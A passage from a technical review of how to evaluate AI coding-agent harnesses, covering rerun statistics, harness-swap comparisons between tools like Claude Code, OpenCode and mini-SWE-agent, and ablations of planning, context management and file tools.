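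Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the resulting error. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each under two prompts. An interval calculated as if all the attempts were independent was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for describing performance on the same 99. Mustahsan and colleagues print a standard-error formula based on the same mistaken assumption, although the intervals in their results are much wider than it would give. A safer method is to average the attempts at each task and then calculate the uncertainty across tasks.

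The intraclass correlation, or ICC, describes how alike the attempts at one task are:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between attempts at the same task. An ICC of 1 means that every attempt at a task has the same outcome. The lower the ICC, the more useful reruns are. For predicting performance on new tasks, even unlimited reruns can narrow an interval only to √ICC of its width with one run. Zhou and colleagues found a median ICC of 0.744, so reruns could narrow the interval by at most 14%. Their models wrote each program in a single response, without tools, and agents can be less consistent.

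Mustahsan and colleagues propose measuring an agent's stability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variance in scores that comes from differences between questions rather than between reruns. They asked models each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tools, 64 times. On the hardest level, GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.304, and reruns could narrow the confidence interval around its accuracy by up to 45%. GPT-5 reached 44.2% accuracy on that level with an ICC of 0.629, which they describe as better consistency. They advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if ICC also rises.

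GPT-5 had a higher ICC than GPT-4o, but the reported figures imply that its results varied more from one attempt to the next, with a within-question variance of about 0.094 against 0.043. GPT-4o's results varied less because it failed nearly every attempt. GPT-5's ICC was higher because it could reliably answer some questions and not others. ICC thus depends on the mix of questions as well as on the agent. The flip rate on a fixed set of tasks is easier to interpret as a measure of whether an agent has become more consistent.

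With a fixed number of runs, testers usually learn more about general performance by adding tasks than by repeating the same ones. In Mustahsan's example, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each. Testers still need two or three attempts per task to estimate the flip rate. If an agent's memory changes during a run, earlier tasks can affect later ones, so testers should restore the starting memory and repeat the whole sequence.

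### Testing many changes at once

If a team tests 20 changes that do nothing, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. All ten comparisons in the cause-chain study were still significant after this correction.

Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. Testers sort the p-values, which measure how often chance alone would give a result at least as extreme. The smallest must be below 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next below 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. This correction can change a conclusion. In one of the flight study's comparisons, the 95% interval ran from +0.0002 to +0.0116, just excluding zero, but the corrected p-value was 0.095, above the 5% threshold. Testers have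 to count every comparison they made, including those they don't report.

### "Not significant" is not "shown to be small"

Two of Liu and Han's comparisons between Claude Code and OpenCode, on the larger task set, gave intervals that include zero:

| Model | Difference in pass rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | −0.2 points | −1.8 to +1.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +2.9 points | −0.3 to +6.1 |

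With DeepSeek, the data rule out a difference of more than 2 points in either direction, at the usual 5% error rate. With Qwen, Claude Code could be 6 points ahead. Reporting both results as "no significant difference" would hide the greater uncertainty with Qwen.

To show that a change has little effect, testers need an equivalence test. They choose the largest difference they would ignore, say 3 points, and check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% because the method is equivalent to two one-sided tests at 5%, one against a large gain and one against a large loss. If the interval extends past either limit but includes zero, the result is inconclusive.

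With 45 tasks and a 13% flip rate, the 90% interval extends almost 9 points to either side of the observed difference. Even if both configurations pass the same number of tasks, one run of each can't rule out a 5-point effect. With 445 tasks, the interval extends 2.8 points to either side, which rules out an effect of 3 points or more only if the observed difference is almost zero.

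## Swapping the whole harness while the model stays fixed

In a harness swap, testers run the same model on the same tasks in two harnesses. The instructions, tools, control loop and handling of long histories all change together, so the swap measures their combined effect. If the model solves six more tasks in OpenCode than in Claude Code, testers can't tell from the swap whether OpenCode's prompt or its search tool made the difference. The result is still useful to someone choosing between the two products.

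Testers first have to decide how much of the harness to swap. Liu and Han set a limit of 300 steps in every harness, blocked the network and left most other settings at their defaults. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, gave three harnesses almost identical system prompts that differed in a short paragraph on tools. Their comparison leaves out most of the effect of each harness's own instructions, so it may understate the difference a user would see.

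### Seven models, three harnesses and a rerun

Most harness comparisons run each pairing once, so a gap could come from the harness or from chance. Liu and Han asked whether changing the harness alters the results more than running the same harness again. They used three harnesses of very different sizes. The instructions and tool descriptions that open every request take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

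The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest, those rated as taking an hour or more. The table gives the number passed in each run.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 11, 11 | 15, 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 19 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 18, 18 | 20, 18 |
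| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 21, 24 | 26, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 27, 27 | 21, 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 | 37 |

Each of the three harnesses comes first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie for first with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, the largest gap between two harnesses is 1.5 points, and the 95% intervals for all three pairwise differences include zero. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent passed five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, a lead of 11 points. In the second run, each harness passed 24 tasks.

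Rerunning the agent and swapping its harness each changed the results of a median of 13% of the 45 tasks, while replacing the model changed 26%. The harnesses also did not seem to specialize in particular tasks. With the two Qwen models, Liu and Han found 12 cases in which two harnesses got different results on the same task in both runs. The same harness won both times in five cases and the winner changed in seven, which is about what chance would produce.

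Equal flip rates on only 45 tasks don't rule out a small harness effect, so Liu and Han ran four of the models on the other 447 usable tasks, of which 445 could be scored. In eight of the twelve pairwise harness comparisons, the 90% interval excludes a gap of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93% to 95% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for a difference.

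Even on the larger set, a single run could be misleading. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best harness scored only 0.2 points higher than the worst. When Liu and Han repeated the run, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. With both runs combined, the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

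Two gaps are larger, and they point in opposite directions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses. Much of this deficit probably comes from responses that OpenCode cut off and did not continue. The gaps shrink to 3.4 and 4.6 points without the tasks on which either harness being compared hit a limit or lost its attempt to a fault. With a higher cap on response length, OpenCode passed 99 of the 146 affected tasks, up from 86, though chance could explain that gain (p = 0.076).

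With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode instead led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. This was the largest of 21 such differences, so luck has probably inflated it. But the gap between OpenCode and each of the other two harnesses varied across models more than chance would predict, so a result for OpenCode on one model is a poor guide to its result on another.

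Liu and Han also ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each harness on spreadsheet and data-analysis tasks. On the 400 spreadsheet tasks, they could rule out differences of more than 2 points between harnesses. On the 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### What the swap did to cost

Cost differed more than pass rate, but only for some models. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, an attempt in the most expensive harness cost 3% more than in the cheapest. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, it cost 8% more. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the same tasks, it cost 3.2 times as much in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. Each solved task with that model cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

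The number of tokens a harness uses depends on the length of its opening instructions, how much history it keeps and how many steps the model takes. A small harness can therefore use many tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

A much larger test found similar differences. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* covers 22 harness configurations and five models, with four attempts at each of 62 terminal tasks. Depending on the model, the most expensive configuration cost 1.8 to 5.0 times as much per task as the cheapest. Codex was the cheapest with GLM-5.3 but 16th cheapest with Kimi-K3. Runta, whose commercial service hosted the runs, also names a best-value harness for each model. When it redrew the tasks at random 4,000 times, Codex stayed first with GLM-5.3 in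 99.6% of the draws, but the winners for the other four models stayed first in only 25% to 53%.

### The case that the harness matters more than the model

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among frontier models of comparable ability, the harness often affects performance more than the model does. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis and base it on control theory. The model receives only what the harness puts in its context, and it can correct a mistake only if the harness returns some sign of it. How well an agent recovers from errors and retains relevant information therefore depends on the harness, and they argue that a better model cannot make up for missing feedback.

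That last step is too strong. A better model can decide to run a test that the harness never asked for, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 no longer needed context resets that had helped its predecessor. The thesis itself is an empirical claim, though, and Zhang and colleagues give a way to refute it. Let $B(M,H)$ be the score of model *M* in harness *H*. They compare

$$HV(M)=\mathrm{Var}_H[B(M,H)] \quad\text{and}\quad MV(H)=\mathrm{Var}_M[B(M,H)],$$

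the variance across harnesses for one model and the variance across models in one harness. If the average $MV$ exceeds the average $HV$ on long tasks with comparable models, the thesis fails.

Some of their evidence comes from public leaderboards. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, each model ran a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified in both SWE-agent, a coding harness, and the leaderboard's general-purpose harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the general-purpose harness. GPT-5 dropped from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini dropped by nearly 48 points. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness, while switching Claude Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points.

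Guo and colleagues likewise found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed between harnesses by more than most of the reported standard errors. Such comparisons are observational, because submitters choose the harness and how long to tune it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment, with three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks, twice each.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
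|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model within one harness. The average variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models. With a 13% flip rate, the standard error for a difference between two model-harness combinations would be about 2.5 points, so the harness effects are probably real.

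But the ratio depends heavily on the choice of models and harnesses. Zhang and colleagues picked models that were nearly tied on a leaderboard. Their full harness had retries, checks and a way to shorten the history, while their minimal one had none of these. Comparing similar models and deliberately different harnesses will produce a high ratio almost regardless of whether models or harnesses matter more in general use. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that 7.8 is universal, and they list the choice of harnesses as an open problem.

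### Testing the thesis on other data

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings. There were 53,100 attempts in all, with three attempts per task at each of three effort levels. One model was not run in one of the harnesses, so the harness averages cover the other 11 models. They range from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. The model averages range from 18.8% to 62.5%, and the model accounts for nearly all the variation in scores.

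The thesis concerns models of comparable ability, and these 12 differ widely in ability, so this result does not refute it. The top three fit the thesis better because they are closer in ability.

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% |

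For these three, the average variance across harnesses is about twice the variance across models, as the thesis predicts. Most of the difference comes from the two OpenAI models' low scores in Claude Code. Without Claude Code, the two variances are about equal. The thesis may also not apply to ShellBench because its tasks are short. The median attempt took 1.3 minutes in Pi, the fastest harness, and 2.9 minutes in OpenClaw, the slowest.

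When models are nearly tied, even a modest harness effect outweighs the difference between them. So the thesis is plausible for someone choosing among the top few models, but wrong for someone choosing between a frontier model and a much weaker one.

The harness can also affect a single model much more than the small gap between harness averages suggests. Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of attempts in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. Each score is based on 900 attempts, so variation between reruns can't plausibly explain the 18-point difference.

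Some of the harness differences depend on what the grader rewards. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right venue, but 331 failed only because the answer did not name the files it relied on. With GPT-6.1 Sol, that happened in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues rescored the benchmark without the criteria on naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Codex moved from fourth place to first. OpenClaw, which six of the authors maintain, came first under the original criteria, but it led Pi by only a hundredth of a point.

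Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 terminal tasks, once in each of three harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK). Pass rates ranged from 48% to 50% with Qwen and from 38% to 46% with MiniMax. At a 13% flip rate, the standard error on 50 tasks is 5.1 points, so even the 8-point gap could easily be chance. These results don't support the thesis, and they are at most weak evidence against it.

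Vats and Golev's best-known figure, that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, is probably too high. Goose's totals average about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen and 550 with MiniMax, less than the opening instructions of mini-SWE-agent alone. An agent that resends its history every turn could hardly use so few, so Goose's count probably leaves out most of that text. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible cause. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, whose counts come from the same kind of record, differed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

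The swap did change how the agents failed. In Goose and OpenCode, 15 to 20 of the 50 attempts ended in what Vats and Golev classified as reasoning failures. They interpret the ones in Goose as the agent stopping when it was stuck. In OpenHands-SDK, only one to three attempts ended that way, and six to eight ended with the agent accepting a wrong solution, which never happened in the other two harnesses. A harness can therefore change when an agent gives up while hardly changing its pass rate.

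### Why the studies disagree

Some of the largest reported gaps come from the adapter, the code that passes a benchmark's tasks to a harness and collects the results. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, ran OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 on 350 programming tasks using two adapters. With the minimal one, the model had to write out its changes as a patch in an exact text format, and the agent solved 19.3% of the tasks. With the full one, the model edited the files and the test software extracted the patch. The agent then solved 71.2%. (An earlier version of the study, which Liu and Han cite, had 19.1% and 73.4%.)

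The model and the harness were the same in both cases. With the minimal adapter, 69% of the patches failed to apply to the code, often because of a wrong line number or a missing line break. The agent solved about 62% of the remaining tasks, so formatting accounts for most of the 52-point gap. A comparison between OpenClaw with the minimal adapter and a coding harness that edits files directly would have measured mainly the adapter's effect.

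Some differences between harnesses remained even with good adapters. Zheng and colleagues ran seven harnesses with three models, three times each, all with full adapters. The best and worst harnesses were 24.3 points apart with Qwen 3.6-flash and about 10 points apart with GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Hermes came first with all three models, and GenericAgent, a harness designed to save tokens, came last. With 350 tasks and three runs, these gaps are too large to be chance.

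Liu and Han also used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and found a difference of less than 2 points between their harnesses on the larger task set. The two studies used different tasks and different kinds of harness. Liu and Han compared three harnesses built for programming, while Zheng and colleagues compared general-purpose ones, some of them mainly personal assistants. The gaps of 34 points or more on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard also come from comparing a coding harness with a general-purpose one. Mature coding harnesses may have converged on similar ways of reading, editing and testing code. imec also found a difference of only two or three tasks among three harnesses it tested on coding.

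A tight limit on tokens or steps can turn a difference in usage into a difference in pass rate. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Liu and Han's three harnesses all passed about 83% of the larger set in the first run. Liu and Han then rescored the finished attempts, counting any that had used more than about 7,900 output tokens as failures. Claude Code dropped to 53.5%, OpenCode to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent to 33.7%. No agent ran under that limit, and an agent told about it might have worked differently. But an evaluation with a tight limit could easily find a 20-point harness effect that disappears with a looser one. Zhang and colleagues allowed 50 steps, which may have favored their more efficient harnesses.

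Many of the small gaps between harnesses come from running each one only once. Scores from repeated runs of an unchanged agent on 500 tasks have a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, if five equally good harnesses each ran once, the best and worst scores would be about 3.5 points apart on average. Liu and Han cite a benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, in which five harnesses span 4.9 points with the model fixed, mostly in single runs. Much of that span could be chance, but a 34-point gap on 50 tasks is too large for chance to explain.

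### Do stronger models need less from a harness?

Zheng and colleagues found the widest gaps with their weakest model. A chart from the finance company Ramp suggests the same pattern. Ramp ran each model in its developer's harness and in a generic one that offers only a command line. According to micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026), GPT-6 Luna, a weak model, lost 9.8 points in the generic harness, while Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4.

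However, a model's general strength doesn't reliably predict how sensitive it is to the harness. In the same data, GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder only 0.8, although they score 42 and 41 on an index of overall ability. In ShellBench, stronger models were more sensitive. The median gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 9.9 points for the top five models and 6.2 for all eleven. Very weak models fail most tasks in any harness, so their scores have less room to vary.

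*Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, by the software developer Naresh Jain (2026), reports a ten-run experiment showing that what a harness adds can depend on the model and the task together. Agents in Codex built a web service from a detailed description, and a build succeeded only if it passed all 178 acceptance tests. Half of the agents also had what Jain calls a behavioral harness, made up of interface specifications, examples and tools for checking the work against them. Jain added this to Codex and did not swap the whole harness.

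| Model | Successes without the addition | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

If the addition had no effect on Luna, a difference this large would occur about 0.3% of the time. With the addition, Luna was as reliable as Sol alone and cost a third less per run ($0.273 against $0.406). Giving Sol the same addition raised its cost to $2.679 per run. Sol had already succeeded in all ten runs without it and had no room to improve, so the experiment doesn't show that strong models gain nothing on harder tasks.

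Luna was also close to succeeding without help. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a summary of the experiment by an AI agent called Foma, reports that Luna's rejected builds passed at least 144 of the 178 tests. Typical faults were a wrong status code or a misnamed setting, which a precise specification can prevent. The experiment added the specifications and the checking tools together, so it doesn't show whether Luna needed the extra information or the feedback.

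### Reading a vendor's claim of a 2-point gain

According to Liu and Han, Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, advertises that its harness ZCode beats Claude Code by 2.4 points with the same model. The first thing to check in such a claim is the number of tasks and runs. With 445 tasks, one run per harness and 13% of tasks changing outcome between runs, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points. Two runs of an unchanged agent would then differ by 2 points or more about a quarter of the time. To detect a true 2-point gain 80% of the time, the vendor would need about 2,500 tasks with one run each, or many reruns on fewer tasks.

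A precise measurement can still be misleading if the vendor tuned its harness on the tasks it reports. Zheng and colleagues included Meta-Harness, a method that automatically rewrites a harness based on the harness's results. Meta-Harness raised GenericAgent's score with GLM 5.1 by 2.8 points, but it was tuned on the same 350 tasks, and they warn against treating its gains as a fair comparison.

The rival harness also needs a fair setup. The buyer should check its version, time and output limits, and network access, and whether its search tools worked. In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode's cut-off responses alone could have produced a 2-point gap. The claim also covers only the models the vendor tested. A company that uses another model should run both harnesses on its own tasks, rerun each one, and check whether swapping harnesses changes more outcomes than rerunning does.

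A harness that really does solve more tasks can also cost more to run. In ShellBench, an average attempt cost $0.29 in Pi and $0.53 in OpenClaw. If a harness at OpenClaw's cost solved 2 percentage points more tasks than one at Pi's, running 1,000 tasks would cost $240 more and yield 20 more successes, or $12 for each additional success.

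## Removing one harness component at a time

Ablations can separately test the components that a harness swap changes together. Most commercial harnesses are hard to test this way because their components depend on one another.

### One loop with three removable parts

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small harness in which they could separately change planning, the tools and the handling of long histories. They kept the loop, the permission checks and a detector for repeated calls the same throughout. They ran three sizes of Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5 on their own servers, using the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

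Each of the four models attempted both benchmarks in 22 settings. Twenty of these combined five ways of managing context with four window sizes. Of the other two, one removed planning and one removed all the general-purpose tools except the shell. This makes 176 combinations of model, benchmark and setting, each run once per task at temperature zero. Fan and colleagues compared settings task by task with McNemar's test and used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%.

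### What "planning off" removed

With planning on, the harness included an instruction to maintain a plan in the system prompt and a reminder to write one before the first action. It also provided a tool for writing and updating the plan, and added the current plan to each later prompt. Turning planning off removed all four together.

The model could still reason about its next steps and list them in an ordinary message. Fan and colleagues therefore say that they measured the effect of a persistent planning scaffold, not of planning as a way of reasoning. The ablation also can't show which part of the scaffold mattered, and the opening reminder alone may have been enough to produce the effect.

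The results on SWE-bench Verified, without and with the scaffold, were:

| Model | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Runs ending without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 68.6% → 27.8% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 15.6% → 24.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 1.4% → 2.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 2.0% → 1.2% |

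Only the weakest model's pass rate changed significantly. When 13% to 22% of tasks flip between passing and failing, the standard error for one pair of runs on 500 tasks is 1.6 to 2.1 points, so the largest model's 2-point drop could easily be chance. That model's cost fell by about 30%.

The same tool had these different effects because the models stop at different points without it. Nemotron 30B stops early. Its median run lasted 5 turns without the plan and 40 with it, and 58.4% of its runs without the plan ended while it was still looking for the relevant code. Nemotron 550B usually fixes the code and then keeps checking it. The plan cut its median run from 108 turns to 74. Fan and colleagues had a language model label the phase of every turn and found that most of the turns it cut were checks after the fix.

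In both cases, the plan probably shows the model how much work remains, which keeps it going if it tends to quit early and lets it stop if it tends to check too much. This explanation is an inference from the trajectories, and no setting tested it directly. A developer who tested only one model would wrongly generalize from it, concluding that the tool makes agents persistent (from the 30B model) or economical (from the 550B model).

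The small model gained from the plan because more of its runs changed a file, not because those runs succeeded more often. Without the plan, 31.4% of its runs changed a file and 13.6% solved the task, so 43% of the runs with an edit succeeded. With the plan, 35% of the runs with an edit succeeded, though the additional edits were probably on harder tasks.

The 120B model doesn't fit a simple trend. With planning on, about 44 more of its 500 runs ended without an edit, too many to be chance. On Terminal-Bench, the 30B model solved 12 tasks with planning and 8 without, and planning cut Mistral's cost by 40%, but it did not change any model's pass rate significantly.

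These results are relevant to Anthropic's decision to stop giving newer models the to-do tools by default. Even if strong models are just as accurate without a written plan, they may cost more to run, so a team that removes the tool should compare costs as well as pass rates.

### Context management and the size of the window

In the setting without context management, a run ended with an error as soon as its history exceeded the context window. The other four settings shortened the history. One replaced old tool output with a stub. Another did the same but saved the original output and gave the model a tool to recall it. A third had the model summarize older messages. The fourth combined all of these, inserting stubs first and summarizing only if the history was still too long.

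The table gives the average gain over no management, across the four models and the four methods.

| Benchmark | 32k window | 64k | 96k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 35.7 points | 15.9 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 9.5 points | 7.5 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

Most of the gain came from preventing context overflow errors. With a 32k window and no context management, 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed, compared with 8.7% at 128k. No runs overflowed with any of the four management methods. The methods hardly changed what the agents did at a given point in a run. They mainly let the runs continue long enough to reach editing and testing.

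An ablation run only at 128k would have made context management look nearly useless, while one run only at 32k would have made it look more important than almost anything else. Reports of such ablations should therefore give the window size and the share of runs that reached the limit. The four methods solved similar numbers of tasks, but the combined one cost the least on average at every window size.

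### Tools or only a shell

Fan and colleagues also removed the tools for reading, searching and editing files and for fetching web pages, so the model had to do this work with shell commands.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools → shell only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, all tools → shell only |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% → 10.2% | 13.5% → 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% → 42.4% | 28.1% → 23.6% |
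| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% → 69.4% | 44.9% → 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% → 45.4% | 37.1% → 43.8% |

The largest Nemotron model solved more SWE-bench tasks with only a shell, at about half the cost, because it packed several operations into one command. The smallest kept calling tools that had been removed. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls, and its average run fell from 71 turns to 15. The model was still trying to act, but through tools it didn't have, which someone looking only at run lengths might mistake for a lack of persistence.

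Mistral's result depended on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, 32.8% of its shell-only runs ended without an edit, compared with 1.2% with all the tools. On Terminal-Bench, it used the shell for 72% of its actions when it had all the tools, and removing the others did not lower its performance.

Vals AI compares models on SWE-bench in a harness with only a shell, and argues that this makes the benchmark test the model rather than the harness. A shell-only harness removes many design choices, but it also tests how well a model uses a shell. Mistral led the 120B Nemotron on SWE-bench by 24.6 points with all the tools and by 3.0 with only a shell.

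A missing edit tool may also explain a failed attempt to reproduce a published score. In *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM*, Sukhareva (2026) describes a case from Qwen's issue tracker. A developer using a shell-only agent got about 28% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with the 53.5% published in a Qwen model card. After the developer added a tool that replaces an exact piece of text in a file, the score rose to 50.7%, with a confidence interval that included the published figure. Qwen states in its card for Qwen3.6-27B that it obtained its SWE-bench scores using an internal harness with a shell and file-edit tools, so the shell-only agent lacked part of the published configuration.

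Sukhareva's account is second-hand and doesn't give the number of tasks or the prompts. Qwen had also corrected some faulty tasks in its version of the benchmark, so the scores may not come from identical task sets. Sukhareva's conclusion that such scores reflect the harness and not the model goes too far. In Fan and colleagues' study, removing the file tools lowered one model's SWE-bench score by 23 points and another's by less than 2, so the size of the effect depends on the model too.

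### A gain that belongs to a bundle

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Both ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with a very small window of 20,480 tokens and 480 seconds per attempt. The control sent the model its full history, and the run ended when the history no longer fit. The treatment made three changes:

- It cut older tool results down to their beginning and end once the prompt filled half the window.
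- It told the model to change its approach when it repeated a failing command or kept rereading without making an edit.
- It corrected or blocked a few predictable command errors and kept oversized setup output out of the context.

Complete solutions rose from 43 with the control to 72 with the treatment. The agent solved 34 tasks with the treatment that it had failed with the control, and failed 5 that it had solved, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The control was not unusually weak. In a separate test with GPT-5.5, its results matched mini-SWE-agent's on 87.6% of 500 tasks, about as often as two runs of one unchanged agent typically match. The treatment also raised the number of complete solutions for three other models, including from 22 to 53 for Devstral.

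Lewis attributes the gain to the package as a whole, not to any one rule. According to the logs, the harness shortened tool output in 140 of the 169 runs, rewrote commands in 117 and sent messages about stalled work in 31. The messages therefore can't explain all 34 gained tasks, but they could explain many of them.

With a larger window of 262,144 tokens, where histories almost never overflowed, the control solved 102 tasks and the treatment 101. The stall messages were still available, so they apparently added little when the model had plenty of room. This suggests that shortening was the main cause of the difference in the small window. But keeping setup output out of the context also saves space, and a repeated command wastes a larger share of a small window than of a large one. Lewis proposes an experiment that would keep the shortening and the command fixes and vary only whether the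 model receives the stall messages.

### Incomplete removals

Fully removing a tool means deleting it from the list of available tools and deleting any instructions to use it from the system prompt. If the instructions remain, the model may call the missing tool, get an error and waste steps. The drop in performance then overstates the tool's value, because the misleading prompt caused part of the drop.

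For the shell-only setting, Fan and colleagues rewrote the instructions to leave out the names of the missing tools. *LocalLSTC* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, lists a matching edit to the instructions for each planner component it removes. For example, when it removes the list of candidate actions, it also stops asking the model to name the best candidate and explain the choice. Testers can check their own removals by searching the saved first request for the component's name.

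A component removed from one part of the harness can also remain in use in another. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) tested an agent in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. It hid the agent's stored observations from the model, but the harness still used them to check actions. The ablation therefore measured the value of showing the observations to the model, which may be less than the value of storing them.

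The same study counted the tasks that contained the specific error each component was meant to prevent. Removing the action checks raised that number from 0 to 30, and hiding the stored observations raised it from 14 to 48. Alongside a pass rate, these counts help show whether each component did its particular job. The study took its criteria for each error from earlier records before the ablation ran, so nobody could choose them to fit the results.

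### Components that never ran

The recall tool in Fan and colleagues' harness seems to have no effect on accuracy. Adding it to the stubs raised the pass rate in 15 of 32 comparisons, lowered it in 14 and left it the same in three. But in 36 of the 64 settings that offered the tool, no model ever called it. The study therefore shows that these models seldom chose to recall old output, but it is much weaker evidence about whether recalling it would help.

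Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that "a component that never executes cannot explain the result." One task in her benchmark seemed ideal for testing a retrieval tool, but the agent worked on it for 41 turns without calling the tool, so both arms of the comparison effectively received the same treatment.

The remedy is to log each use of the component, with its arguments, the size of its output and the step at which that output reached the model. Jarmak removes tasks on which the agent never used the tool, and insists that testers set that rule before they see which arm did better. Otherwise they could choose a rule that drops the tasks that count against the tool.

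Usage logs can mislead testers who compare runs that used a component with runs that didn't. In Lewis's experiment, the model received a stall message only when it was already stuck, so those runs would probably do worse on average even if every message helped. Testers should instead compare all runs where the component was available, whether or not the agent used it, with runs where it was unavailable. They can also report results for only the tasks with recorded use alongside that comparison.

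### Extra work

Many components make an agent do more work, and that alone can help it solve more tasks. Planning roughly quadrupled the number of turns Nemotron 30B took on SWE-bench, so the model could have made about four attempts without planning in the turns it used for one attempt with it.

If attempts without the plan were independent, at least one of two would succeed 1 − (1 − 0.136)² = 25.4% of the time, almost exactly the success rate with planning. Real retries would gain less, because an agent tends to fail the same tasks again. The agent would also need a way to tell which attempt to keep. None of the 176 settings includes a retry, so they can't show whether the plan was better than trying again.

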